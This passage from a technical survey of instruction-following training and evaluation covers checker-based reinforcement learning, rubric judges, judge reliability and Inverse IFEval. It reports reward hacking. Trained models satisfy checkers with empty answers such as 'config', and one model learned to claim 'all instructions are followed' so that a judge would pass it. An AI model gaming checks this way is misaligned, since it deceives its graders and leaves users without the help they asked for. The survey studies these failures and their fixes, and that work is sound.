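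The RLVR stage of the released model added 1.3 points on IFEval (about seven prompts) and 3.4 on IFBench (about ten). These are small gains from a single training run, and chance could explain much of them. Training on checkers alone had a much larger effect, so the small gains don't show that RLVR has little to offer.

### One attempt and 64 attempts

Before training anything, Peng and colleagues checked whether models could already comply with prompts that they failed in a single attempt. They gave the version of Tülu 3 trained only on demonstrations and a small reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, up to 64 attempts each at every IFEval prompt. A prompt counted as solved if at least one attempt satisfied all its constraints under strict marking. The success rate was more than 20% higher with 64 attempts than with one.

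The models often failed prompts that they could sometimes pass, as Dong and colleagues also found with fewer attempts. This is encouraging for reinforcement learning, which makes a model's occasional good answers more likely but has nothing to reward if the model never complies.

However, a model that complies only 5% of the time has a 96% chance of succeeding at least once in 64 attempts. The result is good evidence that the ability exists in some form, but a user who gets one answer from such a model would rarely see it.

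Peng and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to make the models comply more consistently. Tülu 3's strict task-level rate on a single attempt rose from 68.4% to 84.5%, and the reasoning model's rose from 59.9% to 75.6%. Much of the improvement is what we would expect if the training mainly made the models succeed more often on tasks they could already sometimes do, though it may also have taught them new skills.

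### Training directly on checkers

Pyatkin and colleagues call their method IF-RLVR. They took requests from Tülu 3's demonstration data and attached constraints from IFEval and from their own 29 training types. They used a table of conflicts to avoid combining contradictory constraints. Most of their experiments used between 60,000 and 100,000 prompts.

For each prompt, the model writes 16 answers and the checkers score them. An algorithm called GRPO then makes answers that scored above the group's average more likely and answers that scored below it less likely. The reward for an answer *y* to a prompt with *n* constraints is:

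R(y) = v₁(y)·m₁·w₁ + v₂(y)·m₂·w₂ + … + vₙ(y)·mₙ·wₙ

Here vᵢ(y) is the checker's result for constraint *i*. The multiplier mᵢ and weight wᵢ let developers make some constraints count more than others. If a passed check is worth 1 and every multiplier and weight is also 1, an answer that satisfies two of three constraints earns 2. The model thus gets credit for partial success, which the task-level rate would count as a failure.

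This training raised the preference-trained Tülu 3 from 81.1 to 92.2 on IFEval and from 25.5 to 44.6 on IFBench. (The paper's introduction gives the final IFBench score as 45.9, but its tables give 44.6.) The largest gain on IFBench was on word constraints, from 7.0% to 48.1%.

Models trained on prompts with up to five or six constraints did better on both tests than models trained on prompts with fewer, even though IFEval prompts have at most three constraints and IFBench prompts at most two. The IFEval score barely changed when the researchers left all the letter-case constraints, or one group of format constraints, out of the training data. Leaving out length or keyword constraints lowered the score most.

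The researchers also compared reinforcement learning with DPO. They used checkers to assemble about 32,000 prompts, each with one answer that satisfied every constraint and one that didn't, and trained the preference-trained Tülu 3 on them with each method. The model scored 79.7 on IFEval and 29.3 on IFBench after DPO, and 89.7 and 30.6 after reinforcement learning. The researchers emphasize that reinforcement learning scored higher on both tests, but its lead shrank from ten points on IFEval, whose constraint types were in the training material, to 1.3 points on IFBench, or about four prompts. In this comparison, most of reinforcement learning's advantage over DPO did not carry over to the new constraints.

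### Passing the checks without doing the task

IF-RLVR rewards a model only for meeting constraints that a program can check, so the model can earn the full reward without doing the task the user asked for. InstructGPT's reward had no term for meeting such constraints.

Pyatkin and colleagues give the example of a request for a tiramisu recipe in which no word may appear twice. A usable recipe repeats words such as "the" and "cream", so the model must write either a proper recipe that breaks the rule or a strange text that keeps it. Many models favor the recipe, whereas models trained with IF-RLVR tend to favor the constraint. A short list of ingredients with no repeated words would earn full reward.

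The conflict is partly built into that request, but models also neglect tasks that are compatible with the constraints. One prompt asked how far a flower shop should cut its prices to maximize profit. It also required at least 972 words, at least six highlighted sections, five uses of the word "interview" and several other keywords. A response could have met all of these constraints and still solved the problem, but a model trained with programs that check such constraints filled its answer with the keywords, repeated in bold, and did not attempt the calculation.

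This is reward hacking, in which a model earns reward in a way its developers didn't intend. The fall in Tülu 3's AlpacaEval score from 33.5 to 21.3 fits this pattern. So does a comparison in which GPT-4.1 rated how well answers met the request with the constraints removed, and gave higher ratings to the model from before the training.

In an extreme case, Qwen2.5-7B was trained using programs that check whether instructions were followed, straight after pretraining and with no demonstrations or preference training. It scored 87.8 on IFEval and 53.7 on IFBench, where Tülu 3 scored 44.6. But it scored only 1.1 on AlpacaEval 2 and 15.3 on GSM8K, a test of grade-school math, so it would have been nearly useless as an assistant.

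Frontier models have this problem too. In an example from the October 2026 paper on reward hacking, DeepSeek V4 Pro was asked for an explanation containing exactly five numbers. It wrote "No. 0 1 2 3 4" and passed. Three judge models rated the answer's quality 2.00 out of 10 on average, compared with 9.33 for the model's answer to the same request without the constraint.

The researchers also compared three Olmo 3 models before and after RLVR. All three satisfied more of IFBench's constraints afterward but gave worse answers. Olmo 3's reinforcement learning covered other kinds of task too, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of the instruction checkers.

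In a cleaner test, they used IF-RLVR to train Tülu 3 8B and two small Qwen3 models themselves, each with and without a reasoning trace. On average, the share of IFBench prompts passed rose from 26.98% to 44.93%, while the quality rating, this time from GPT-5.6 Sol alone, fell from 4.51 to 2.96 out of 10.

Quality fell by 1.26 points on average even on prompts where the model had already satisfied the constraints before IF-RLVR. Some loss of quality might be unavoidable when a constraint rules out the best answer. But the constraints didn't force this loss, because the model's earlier answers satisfied them and scored higher on average. For example, one user asked what a piece of code does and allowed no word more than five times. The original answer explained the code in three sentences, passed the check and got 7 out of 10. After IF-RLVR, the model answered only "config", which also passed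 but got 1 out of 10.

### Rewarding the answer as well

Pyatkin and colleagues tried adding a reward model of the kind used in RLHF. An answer that earned any reward from the checkers gained an extra point if the reward model scored it above a threshold, roughly the average score, and lost half a point otherwise. This brought AlpacaEval back up to 31.6, with 86.1 on IFEval and 30 on IFBench. Training on the new constraints had raised IFBench from 25.5 to 44.6, and adding the reward model removed about three quarters of that gain, though the researchers describe the loss in instruction following as slight.

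In VERIF, the method Peng and colleagues used, a program checks length, format and keywords, and a judge model decides whether the answer meets the other constraints, such as those on style and content. The reward is the average of the two verdicts. After this training, the version of Tülu 3 trained only on demonstrations rose from 7.9 to 22.0 on AlpacaEval 2, and the small reasoning model slipped from 16.6 to 15.5. IF-RLVR started from a much stronger version of Tülu 3 and ended near the same level, so although VERIF's results look much better, it remains uncertain whether the mixed reward would protect a model that already answers well.

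The October 2026 paper proposes a method called CALIF, which needs neither a reward model nor a judge. It starts from Bayes' rule. For a request *x*, constraints *c* and an answer *y*:

log p(y|x,c) = log p(c|x,y) + log p(y|x) − log p(c|x)

The first term on the right is high when the answer satisfies the constraints, and the checkers approximate it. The second, which IF-RLVR leaves out, is high when *y* is a likely answer to the request alone. The third doesn't depend on the answer. The researchers estimate the second term with a frozen copy of the model from before the training, averaging the log-probabilities it gives the answer's tokens when the request is stripped of its constraints. A one-word reply such as "config" would score low because it is an unlikely response to a request to explain code.

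Simply rewarding high likelihood taught Qwen3-1.7B to write long, repetitive text, because repetition is easy to predict. Its average answer grew from 485 to 1,677 tokens, and its quality rating fell from 3.98 to 1.91.

CALIF therefore rewards answers whose likelihood falls within a range. To set the range, the frozen model writes one answer to the request with the constraints and one to the request without them. The likelihood of the first is normally the lower limit and that of the second the upper limit, both calculated given the request without the constraints.

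| Likelihood of the new answer | Reward |
|---|---|
| Below the lower limit | The checkers' reward |
| Between the limits | The checkers' reward plus 0.1, if the answer passes any check |
| Above the upper limit | Zero |

Across the same five model settings, CALIF raised the share of IFBench prompts passed from 26.98% to 34.64% and left the quality rating almost unchanged, at 4.59. Quality stayed level on prompts that the models had passed before training. CALIF's gain in compliance was only about two fifths of IF-RLVR's, though some of IF-RLVR's extra gain came from answers like "config".

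The researchers tested whether a stronger KL penalty, of the kind used for InstructGPT, would have the same effect as CALIF. With Qwen3-1.7B, a penalty strong enough to restore the original quality raised the share of prompts passed only from 22.22% to 23.00%. CALIF raised it to 28.78% at about the same quality.

CALIF also helped on three other tests that grade answers against written criteria. It improved on the original models in 40 of 45 comparisons, while IF-RLVR did so in 14. But all the models had between 1.7 and 8 billion parameters, so it is unclear whether CALIF would help the frontier models that show the same problem.

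The researchers also tried using judge models to supply the quality bonus. These rewards generally led to higher quality ratings than CALIF, but CALIF did better on most other measures. During training, the judges used the same prompt that GPT-5.6 Sol later used to rate quality, which may explain part of their advantage.

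## AdvancedIF and the use of models as graders

Programs can't reliably check many of the instructions people give, such as to keep a gentle tone, stay on topic or write for young children. To test whether a model follows them, researchers usually have a judge model grade each answer against a rubric of yes-or-no criteria. The score therefore depends on both the model that wrote the answer and the model that graded it.

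### From one score to many questions

*INFOBENCH* (Qin, Song and colleagues, 2024), an early test of this kind, splits 500 instructions into 2,250 yes-or-no questions. One instruction is to write ten one-sentence hotel reviews, half of them positive, and a two-sentence summary. One of its eight questions is whether each review is one sentence long, and a single two-sentence review makes the answer "no". Another is whether the summary captures the key points.

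Three experts graded five models' answers to 50 of the instructions, first with an overall score from 1 to 5 and then with the questions. The experts' agreement about which of two models had done better was 0.284 with overall scores and 0.532 with the questions, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. The experts had already read the answers when they reached the questions, which may explain some of the improvement.

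GPT-4 then answered the same questions and matched the experts' majority verdict 89% of the time, compared with 84% for crowd workers. It cost about $19 and took an hour, while the experts cost $1,416 and took 24 hours.

### How AdvancedIF works

*AdvancedIF* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to longer and harder requests. Experts hired through Surge, a data-labeling company, wrote 1,645 dialogues, each with a rubric of up to 20 criteria. The same person wrote a dialogue's final request and the first draft of its rubric, so the rubric should reflect what the request meant. InstructGPT's raters had to guess the intent behind requests written by strangers.

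Some of the dialogues consist of a single request with at least six instructions. In others, the final answer must follow instructions from earlier in the conversation. The rest have a system prompt, which contains standing instructions that an application's developer gives the model before the user writes. OpenAI's o3-mini judges the final answer against each criterion, and the answer passes only if it meets all of them.

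| Kind of dialogue | Dialogues | Average criteria | GPT-5 | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude 4 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single complex request | 402 | 7.4 | 86.9 | 83.4 | 75.9 |
| Instructions from earlier turns | 736 | 6.1 | 73.9 | 73.3 | 61.8 |
| System prompt | 507 | 9.8 | 72.8 | 67.3 | 53.8 |
| Average of the three | | | 77.9 | 74.7 | 63.8 |

These scores don't measure how often the models fail in ordinary use. The experts wrote the dialogues to be difficult, and the researchers kept only those in which a model's final answer had failed.

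The all-or-nothing rule also makes the scores sensitive to small errors by the judge. If a model met every criterion but the judge wrongly failed 2% of them at random, the model would score about 86% with 7.4 criteria per dialogue, close to GPT-5's result on single requests. Wrong passes would raise the score. The test therefore needs a very accurate judge, but o3-mini's verdicts only partly match those of human experts. On a separate set of graded answers, its F1 score was 0.723, where a perfect grader scores 1. F1 combines the share of a grader's positive verdicts that are right with the share of actual positives it finds.

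### Training on rubric rewards

He et al. also used rubrics to train Llama 4 Maverick, an open-weight model from Meta, where most of them work. They first fine-tuned one copy of the model to write rubrics, since experts could not write enough for training. They then trained another copy as a judge, using experts' verdicts and reasons. This raised the judge's F1 score from 0.515 to 0.728, about level with o3-mini. Finally, they trained the model itself with reinforcement learning, giving a reward of 1 when an answer met every criterion and 0 otherwise.

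The model's average on AdvancedIF rose from 51.4 to 58.1. It also gained 2.9 points on MultiChallenge, another test of conversations, and 0.1 on IFEval, where it already scored 89.9. The AdvancedIF answers were graded by o3-mini, which was not the judge used in training, so the model can't have gained just by exploiting quirks of the training judge, though it could still have exploited weaknesses that the two judges share.

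The researchers recommend the all-or-nothing reward because it gave a higher average score than a reward for the share of criteria met (53.6) or a mixture of the two (55.7). However, the evidence for it is mixed. The mixture's three category scores in the same table average 52.8, not 55.7, and the model trained on the share of criteria scored 64.4 on instructions from earlier turns, eight points more than the all-or-nothing model.

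Early in training, the model learned to add remarks such as "all instructions are followed" to its answers, and the judge wrongly passed those answers. Such remarks don't fool a program that counts words, although models find other ways to satisfy checkers without doing the task. He and colleagues added two criteria to every rubric, one against such remarks and one against answers that break off mid-sentence. They report that this solved the problem in their experiments.

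### Judges miss violations

Wen, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *IF-RewardBench*, compared the verdicts of 22 judges with those of humans to find out how well the judges recognize compliance. Their test has 842 instructions and 6,011 answers from 16 models. Two people independently checked each answer against each constraint, except where a script could do it, and a third person settled disagreements.

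The researchers also tested whether judges could rank answers to the same instruction. They counted one answer as better than another only if it satisfied every constraint the other did and at least one more, so they didn't have to decide whether, for example, missing a word limit is worse than using the wrong tone. All the answers to an instruction came from one model, and annotators removed pairs that differed greatly in writing quality, so that a judge couldn't do well just by picking the better-written answer.

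| Grader | F1 on satisfied constraints | F1 on violated constraints | Ranking (Kendall's tau) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 0.923 | 0.744 | 0.755 |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 0.909 | 0.681 | 0.609 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.887 | 0.610 | 0.525 |
| GLM-4.6 | 0.880 | 0.531 | 0.422 |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 0.845 | 0.335 | 0.238 |

Kendall's tau is 1 if a grader puts every pair in the right order and −1 if it reverses every pair. If there were no ties, Gemini-3-Pro's 0.609 would mean it ordered about 80% of pairs correctly, and the human figure would mean about 88%.

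The first column overstates how good the judges are. The answers satisfied 74.6% of the constraints, so a grader that passed everything would score roughly 0.85 in that column, about the same as Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. The second column separates the judges much more clearly, because a judge has to detect violations to score well on it.

*MCJudgeBench* (Lee, Koh and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar weakness. Human annotators marked 555 of its 653 constraints as satisfied, 33 as partly satisfied and 65 as violated. Judges that performed well overall were not always as reliable on the two rarer groups.

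In IF-RewardBench, judges did best on constraints about numbers and format. They did worst on style and on fitting a described situation, the constraints that a program is least able to check in their place. They also graded answers from stronger models less accurately, so the same judge may become less reliable as models improve.

The results do support the use of rubrics. When GLM-4.6 compared whole answers instead of checking constraints one at a time, its tau fell from 0.422 to 0.270. Reward models, the kind of grader used to train InstructGPT, can only score whole answers, and the best one tested reached a tau of 0.133. They learn general preferences, and this test is designed to remove much of what those preferences favor.

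### A judge against a checker

Kutomanov cites an experiment in which a judge passed about three times as many answers as a program did. The experiment used ManyIFEval, a test that attaches as many as ten checkable constraints to a writing task. In *When Instructions Multiply*, Harada, Yamazaki and colleagues (2025) graded the answers with both programs and GPT-4o, which received no examples of correct grading.

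| Constraints per task | Tasks passed by the checkers | Tasks passed by GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 57.4% | 81.5% |
| 10 | 21.3% | 65.7% |

When tasks had ten constraints, GPT-4o must have wrongly marked at least 44% of them as passed. Its grades also obscured much of the effect of adding constraints, since the pass rate fell by 36 points according to the checkers but by only 16 according to GPT-4o.

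Fairly modest leniency on each constraint could produce an error this large. If constraints succeeded or failed independently, the checkers' result would correspond to 86% of constraints satisfied and GPT-4o's to 96%. When all ten constraints must hold, that ten-point difference per constraint becomes a threefold difference in the overall result.

GPT-4o dates from 2024, but newer judges also make mistakes that a program wouldn't. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) had twelve models judge IFEval's constraints one at a time. The models' agreement with IFEval's checking programs ranged from 81% of constraints for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 91% for GPT-5.

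### When two judges agree by chance

For tone or audience, there is no checker to compare a judge with, so researchers often compare judges with each other. The share of verdicts on which two judges agree can be misleading, because two judges who pass nearly everything will agree most of the time even if they notice different faults. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of cases on which the judges agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each one passes an answer. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

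Suppose two judges each grade the same 100 criteria and pass 90 of them:

| | Judge B passes | Judge B fails |
|---|---|---|
| Judge A passes | 86 | 4 |
| Judge A fails | 4 | 6 |

The two judges agree on 92 of the 100 criteria, so pₒ is 0.92. If their verdicts were unrelated, both would pass 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of criteria and both would fail 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%, making pₑ 0.82. Kappa is then 0.10 / 0.18, or 0.56. It is lower than the raw agreement because the judges agree much less about failures. Of the 14 criteria that at least one judge failed, both failed only 6. If each judge had passed half the criteria, the same 92% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.84.

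Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *COMPLEXIF*, measured agreement this way on answers from 14 models. ComplexIF mainly tests constraints that users add over a conversation, but half of it uses rubrics modeled on AdvancedIF's. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and the open-weight GPT-OSS 120B all graded the same answers, and an answer had to meet every criterion to pass.

Any two judges gave the same verdict on 94% to 96% of criteria, including those that a program decided, on which the judges could not differ. On the criteria they did judge, they agreed 93% to 95% of the time, but chance alone would have produced about 85% agreement. Kappa, which corrects for this, was only 0.53 to 0.64.

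Because of these disagreements, a model's highest and lowest scores from the three judges differed by 7.1 points on average and by as much as 8.7. Claude Opus 4.6 was generally the most lenient judge and GPT-5.5 the strictest. The judges still ranked the models in almost the same order, with a rank correlation of at least 0.97 between any two judges, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

Comparisons between models graded by the same judge are therefore more reliable than absolute scores. GPT-5's score of 77.9 on AdvancedIF is the percentage of its answers that o3-mini passed, and the score might well have been several points higher or lower with another judge. GPT-5's 14-point lead over Claude 4 Sonnet is much more likely to hold with a different judge.

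Small leads are less reliable. In ComplexIF, Claude Sonnet 4.6 led Gemini 3.1 Pro by 0.8 points with Claude Opus 4.6 as the judge, but Sonnet trailed by 3.6 points with GPT-5.5 as the judge. GPT-5 leads Gemini 3 Pro on AdvancedIF by only 3.2 points, and the benchmark's judge came from the same developer as GPT-5. A comparison using one judge is fair only if the judge makes similar mistakes about both models. Training a model against a judge can also make the judge's mistakes differ between models, as happened with the remarks in AdvancedIF's early training.

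### Several judges

One remedy is to have the same judge grade an answer several times and take the majority verdict. This can cancel random errors, but it can't correct a judge that consistently misses the same violation. In Wen and colleagues' experiment, five votes raised GLM-4.6's tau from 0.422 to 0.484, but seven votes added nothing and nine did slightly worse. Qwen-3-32B gained almost nothing from voting. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) found consistent but diminishing gains from voting when judges graded research and coding agents.

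Using judges from different developers should help more, since their errors are less likely to coincide. It also addresses self-preference, models' tendency to grade their own answers more leniently. Pombal and colleagues found that Qwen 3 235B was about 30% more likely to pass an answer that broke one of IFEval's constraints if it had written the answer itself than if an unrelated model had. Most of the other judges showed the same tendency on IFEval, but the difference was statistically significant for only one of them.

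Taking the majority verdict of five judges from different developers reduced this bias without lowering accuracy, though some bias remained. If most of the judges share a weakness, they will still outvote the rest. Averaging scores, as Xu and colleagues do across their three judges, makes a result less dependent on any single judge but doesn't show that the average is right.

### Programs where possible, judges elsewhere

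A second remedy is to use programs to check whatever they can, as Peng and colleagues did when they trained models with VERIF. *Deconstructing Instruction-Following* (2026) scores some constraints with programs and uses GPT-4o-mini for semantic and legal ones. GPT-4o-mini's verdicts had an agreement score of 0.82 with those of human experts. Using programs removes judge error on the criteria they can check, but in ComplexIF's rubrics those were only 2,044 of 10,003.

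The designers of a test can sort its constraints into these two groups in advance. For instructions that nobody has sorted, Su, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification on Instruction Following of LLMs*, propose a system called NSVIF:

1. A language model lists the constraints in an instruction and writes a logical formula for how they combine, for example when one applies only if another does.
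2. The model sorts them into constraints that code can check and constraints that depend on meaning.
3. It writes a Python program for each constraint of the first kind and a short prompt for a judge model for each of the second.
4. A solver, a program that works out whether logical formulas hold, combines the verdicts.

The researchers tested NSVIF on 820 answers, 429 of which violated their instructions. An ordinary judge based on GPT-4.1 passed 347 of the 429, while NSVIF, using the same model, passed 23. NSVIF failed 18 compliant answers and the ordinary judge failed two, but NSVIF was far more accurate overall, with an F1 score of 94.8% against 69.1%.

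A version that split the instruction and used the solver, but had the judge model check every constraint, scored 84.0%. Much of the improvement therefore came from dividing up the problem, as with rubrics, and the rest from running code.

The test suits NSVIF well, since the same researchers built both and code can check eight of the test's ten constraint types. They chose the other two, topic and tone, as the least subjective of their kind. NSVIF also needs a capable model. With GPT-4o-mini it scored 37.3%, compared with 66.6% for the ordinary judge. GPT-4o-mini often assigned topic constraints to code and then wrote simple keyword searches to check them.

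NSVIF still relies on a judge model to check tone and topic, and wrong verdicts on such constraints caused 12 of the 18 cases in which it wrongly failed a response. People also disagree about constraints that no program can check. In IF-RewardBench, Cohen's kappa for the annotators' first round of verdicts was 0.67, and they had to discuss their disagreements to produce a standard for evaluating judge models.

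## Inverse IFEval and instructions that go against trained habits

Training gives models defaults, such as formatting advice as bullet points and commenting code. Many instructions don't conflict with these defaults, so a model can pass an instruction-following test partly by doing what it would have done anyway. Most of the requests in Inverse IFEval do conflict with them.

### Eight kinds of unusual request

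For *Inverse IFEval*, Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2026) listed conventions they had seen in supervised fine-tuning data and reversed each one. Experts wrote the first questions, language models generated more, and experts reviewed the results. The test has 506 questions in English and 506 in Chinese.

| Type | Questions | What the model has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Question correction | 90 | Point out a fault in the question, such as a set of options that are all wrong |
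| Intentional textual flaws | 86 | Make an exact number of typos |
| Code without comments | 198 | Write working code and leave out the comments |
| Counter-conventional formatting | 82 | Give ten pieces of advice without a list or paragraph breaks |
| Deliberately incorrect answers | 186 | Answer ten easy questions and get only five right |
| Instructional induction | 154 | Answer a simple question that resembles a standard math problem |
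| Mid-turn instruction modification | 108 | Ignore requests that the same message later withdraws |
| Counterfactual answering | 108 | Answer from a passage that contradicts the facts |

In one instructional induction question, two runners both run to the end of a 400-meter path, and the model has to state how far each ran. The question also includes their speeds, which aren't needed for the answer.

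A judge model grades each answer against criteria written for that question. Zhang and colleagues chose a judge and a prompt format separately for each type, which helped raise the judges' accuracy from 88% to 98% on answers that experts had also scored. They don't describe testing the judges on new answers, so 98% may be slightly too high.

### Which models did well

The researchers tested 22 models, all from 2025 or earlier. These are eleven of them, with separate English scores for two of the types:

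| Model | English | Chinese | Question correction | Deliberately incorrect answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 (high) | 75.7 | 76.5 | 56.7 | 78.9 |
| GPT-5 (high) | 73.7 | 76.0 | 60.0 | 75.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70.6 | 74.5 | 53.3 | 86.0 |
| Claude 4 Opus (thinking) | 67.2 | 73.8 | 29.6 | 90.3 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 64.6 | 60.0 | 65.9 | 32.6 |
| GLM-4.5 | 58.3 | 67.0 | 22.2 | 80.3 |
| Qwen3-235B (thinking) | 54.2 | 70.6 | 5.9 | 58.4 |
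| GPT-4.1 | 50.3 | 47.5 | 51.9 | 30.8 |
| Kimi K2 | 46.4 | 43.8 | 40.7 | 25.1 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 40.3 | 43.3 | 34.8 | 21.9 |
| Qwen3-30B-Instruct | 30.4 | 31.4 | 27.0 | 14.3 |

Zhang and colleagues also compared 15 models' ranks on Inverse IFEval and IFEval. Qwen3-235B-Instruct fell furthest, from 5th on IFEval to 13th on Inverse IFEval in their chart (their text says 15th). GPT-OSS-120B fell from 4th to 9th, Kimi K2 from 8th to 12th, Claude 4 Opus without thinking from 7th to 10th, and o4-mini from 3rd to 5th. Three of these five models answer without writing a reasoning trace first. The ranks exaggerate some of the differences, because IFEval is saturated and a point or two there can move a model several places.

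The models were capable of answering most of the questions they failed. When the researchers drew 32 answers to each question and counted only the best, four of the five models they tried scored close to or above 90.

Inverse IFEval attributes the failures to "cognitive inertia", meaning that models stick to conventions they learned in training. This is an inference from the kinds of mistakes the models made, because the study did not vary their training. Some mistakes fit the explanation well. When told it could answer only one of five easy questions correctly, Doubao-Seed-1.6 answered all five correctly. Others look like a different weakness. When asked to write three sentences with one, two and three typos respectively, Claude 4 Opus put four in the third, which miscounting can explain but a habit of correct spelling can't.

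### How a preference becomes a default

Suppose raters compare pairs of equally accurate answers and choose the longer one 62% of the time. A reward model trained like InstructGPT's can fit those choices by scoring the longer answer half a point higher, since the sigmoid of 0.5 is about 0.62. Reinforcement learning then makes longer answers more likely. If few training prompts mention length, training doesn't limit this change to requests where a long answer is welcome, so long answers become the default. DPO can produce the same default by training directly on the pairs.

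When a user asks for at most 100 words, the request makes long answers less likely, but it competes with the model's trained habit of writing them. Training may even have weakened the request's effect. If raters seldom saw answers that broke a limit, the reward model might have learned to subtract only 0.3 points for breaking one. An answer that gained 0.5 points from its extra length would then still score 0.2 points higher overall, and training would reinforce ignoring the limit.

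The preference for length in real data can be about this strong. The 2024 version of *Following Length Constraints in Instructions*, a study by researchers at Meta and New York University, used 3,200 pairs of answers that people had ranked. It reports that, leaving out pairs of nearly equal length, people preferred the longer answer in 1,894 pairs and the shorter in 1,083, or 64% for the longer answer. That percentage isn't certain, because another figure in the paper fits only if the two counts are swapped. Longer answers may also have been better, but the reward model would learn to favor length either way.

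### How often models broke length limits

In *Following Length Constraints in Instructions*, Yuan, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) added a word limit to 802 requests from AlpacaEval 2. Each limit was the length of the shortest answer that GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3 Opus and Mistral Large gave to the same request without a limit. The limits were therefore achievable, but usually lower than a model's default length. The 2024 version of the paper also reports how many answers exceeded the limits when models weren't told about them.

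| Model | Over the limit when not told | Over the limit when told |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo (April 2024) | 77.1% | 49.3% |
| GPT-4o | 77.8% | 39.0% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 57.8% | 37.0% |
| Mistral Large | 49.7% | 17.6% |
| Llama 3 70B Instruct | 84.2% | 10.2% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 88.6% | 7.0% |

The two Llama 3 models had the wordiest defaults of the six but broke the stated limits least often, so a model with a strong default can still follow an instruction that goes against it. It also matters whether the model has learned to set the default aside when a request calls for it. GPT-4 Turbo, a much stronger model, did this much less reliably. Some of the violations may be tiny, since the word counter treats "don't" as two words.

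To teach models to use the limit, Yuan and colleagues changed the preference data. They made two new pairs from each pair whose answers differed by at least ten words. In one, the prompt had a limit that both answers met, and the preferred answer stayed the same. In the other, the limit fell between the two lengths, so only the shorter answer met it, and that answer became the preferred one, whatever the raters had chosen. They then ran DPO on the 5,954 new pairs together with the originals.

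After ordinary DPO on the original pairs alone, the base version of Llama 2 70B broke 65.8% of the limits and the chat version broke 15.1%. Adding the new pairs reduced these rates to 7.1% and 2.7%. When the researchers cut the limits to as little as a tenth of the original, the base version trained with the new pairs still broke fewer than 10%, while the one trained with ordinary DPO broke almost all of the shortest limits.

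They also tried a version of DPO that discourages long answers in general. That model wrote less when given no limit (187 words on average, compared with 211 after ordinary DPO), but it still broke 45.0% of the limits because it hadn't learned to adjust its length to the request. The model trained on the new pairs averaged 220 words without a limit and 151 with one, so it learned to shorten its answers when asked without writing less by default.

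Preference training can also shorten answers. Ordinary DPO shortened the chat model's answers from 296 words to 218, and its rate of length-limit violations fell from 28.2% to 15.1%, even though the training didn't include length limits.

Models can also write too little. *LIFEBENCH* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) reports that models asked for very long texts, such as a 10,000-word novel, often write far too little, stop early or refuse. A preference for longer answers can't explain this. The violation rates above are for models from 2024, but *LARFT* (2026) describes precise length limits as a persistent challenge.

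### Habits from pretraining

Defaults can also come from pretraining, before any preference training. The Inverse Scaling Prize, a contest announced in 2022, offered money for tasks on which larger language models did worse than smaller ones. One winning task asked for a well-known saying with a different last word, and larger models were more likely to write the usual ending. Many of the models tested had been trained only to predict text, so this habit could not have come from raters, and presumably came from memorizing the saying.

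Larger models now seem to follow some of these instructions better. In *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following* (2026), researchers told small language models to choose a wrong answer to questions they could answer correctly. The smallest kept choosing the right answer, while larger models complied much more often. The larger Qwen3 models also generally did better on Inverse IFEval.

### Measuring the default first

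Inverse IFEval assumes that all models share the habits its questions oppose. *ReFormBench* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2026) instead recorded how each of ten models formatted its answers to 910 questions when given no formatting instructions, then asked the same questions with three formatting constraints at a time. A ban on bullet points counted as a correction only if the model had used bullet points in its first answer to that question.

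A correction counted as a success only if the model made it in every version of the request that called for it. The best model, Kimi K3, succeeded on 80% of single corrections and 50% of sets of three. The ten models' combined scores for single corrections, pairs and sets of three ranged from 34% to 65%. The researchers had discarded the instructions that models found easiest, so ordinary users should see higher rates.

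These figures show that models often fail to change their default formatting, but don't show whether they would have done better on constraints that matched it. In *Harness-IF*, Huang, Que and colleagues (2026) made a similar comparison for coding agents, which are models that edit and run code over many steps. They based their rules largely on instructions in public software projects. To find the models' default behavior, they ran the tasks on nine models without the rule, though they had to label some rules by other means.

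All 12 models in the main test had a lower compliance rate on rules that opposed the defaults than on all rules combined. The gap averaged 5.8 percentage points and ranged from 3.6 for GLM-5.1 to 7.4 for Seed-2.0-Pro. Claude Opus 4.7, the best model, followed 85.9% of all rules and 78.6% of those that opposed the defaults. Because the opposing rules made up about half of all the verdicts, the average gap between them and the remaining rules was about 12 points.

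A judge model took part in 87% of the verdicts, and it was unreliable. In a small comparison, only 62% of verdicts stayed the same when another judge replaced it. But the gap was larger, at 13.1 points, on rules that programs alone could check, so the judge's errors probably didn't create it. Rules that oppose a default may also be harder for other reasons, such as the amount of work they require, which could explain some or all of the gap.

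### False premises and hedging since InstructGPT

InstructGPT accepted the false premise that people should eat socks after meditating. Question correction in Inverse IFEval tests a related weakness with multiple-choice questions that have no right answer among their options, though most people would assume there is one. Half of the 22 models scored below 30 on these questions in English, and the best, GPT-OSS-120B, scored 65.9.

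In one question, a full cup of water weighs 150 grams, and it weighs 100 grams after someone pours out two thirds of the water. The empty cup must weigh 75 grams, but the options are 25, 35, 45 and 55. Claude 4 Opus calculated 75 and wrote that there might be an issue with the problem, but then chose 45 as "a reasonable middle value among the choices."

Reasoning doesn't reliably prevent this. The thinking versions of Qwen3-235B and Qwen3-30B beat the Instruct versions overall but did worse on question correction in both languages. In English, the larger model's thinking version scored 5.9 on question correction, while its Instruct version scored 34.8. The versions also differ in their training, so the reasoning trace may not be the cause.

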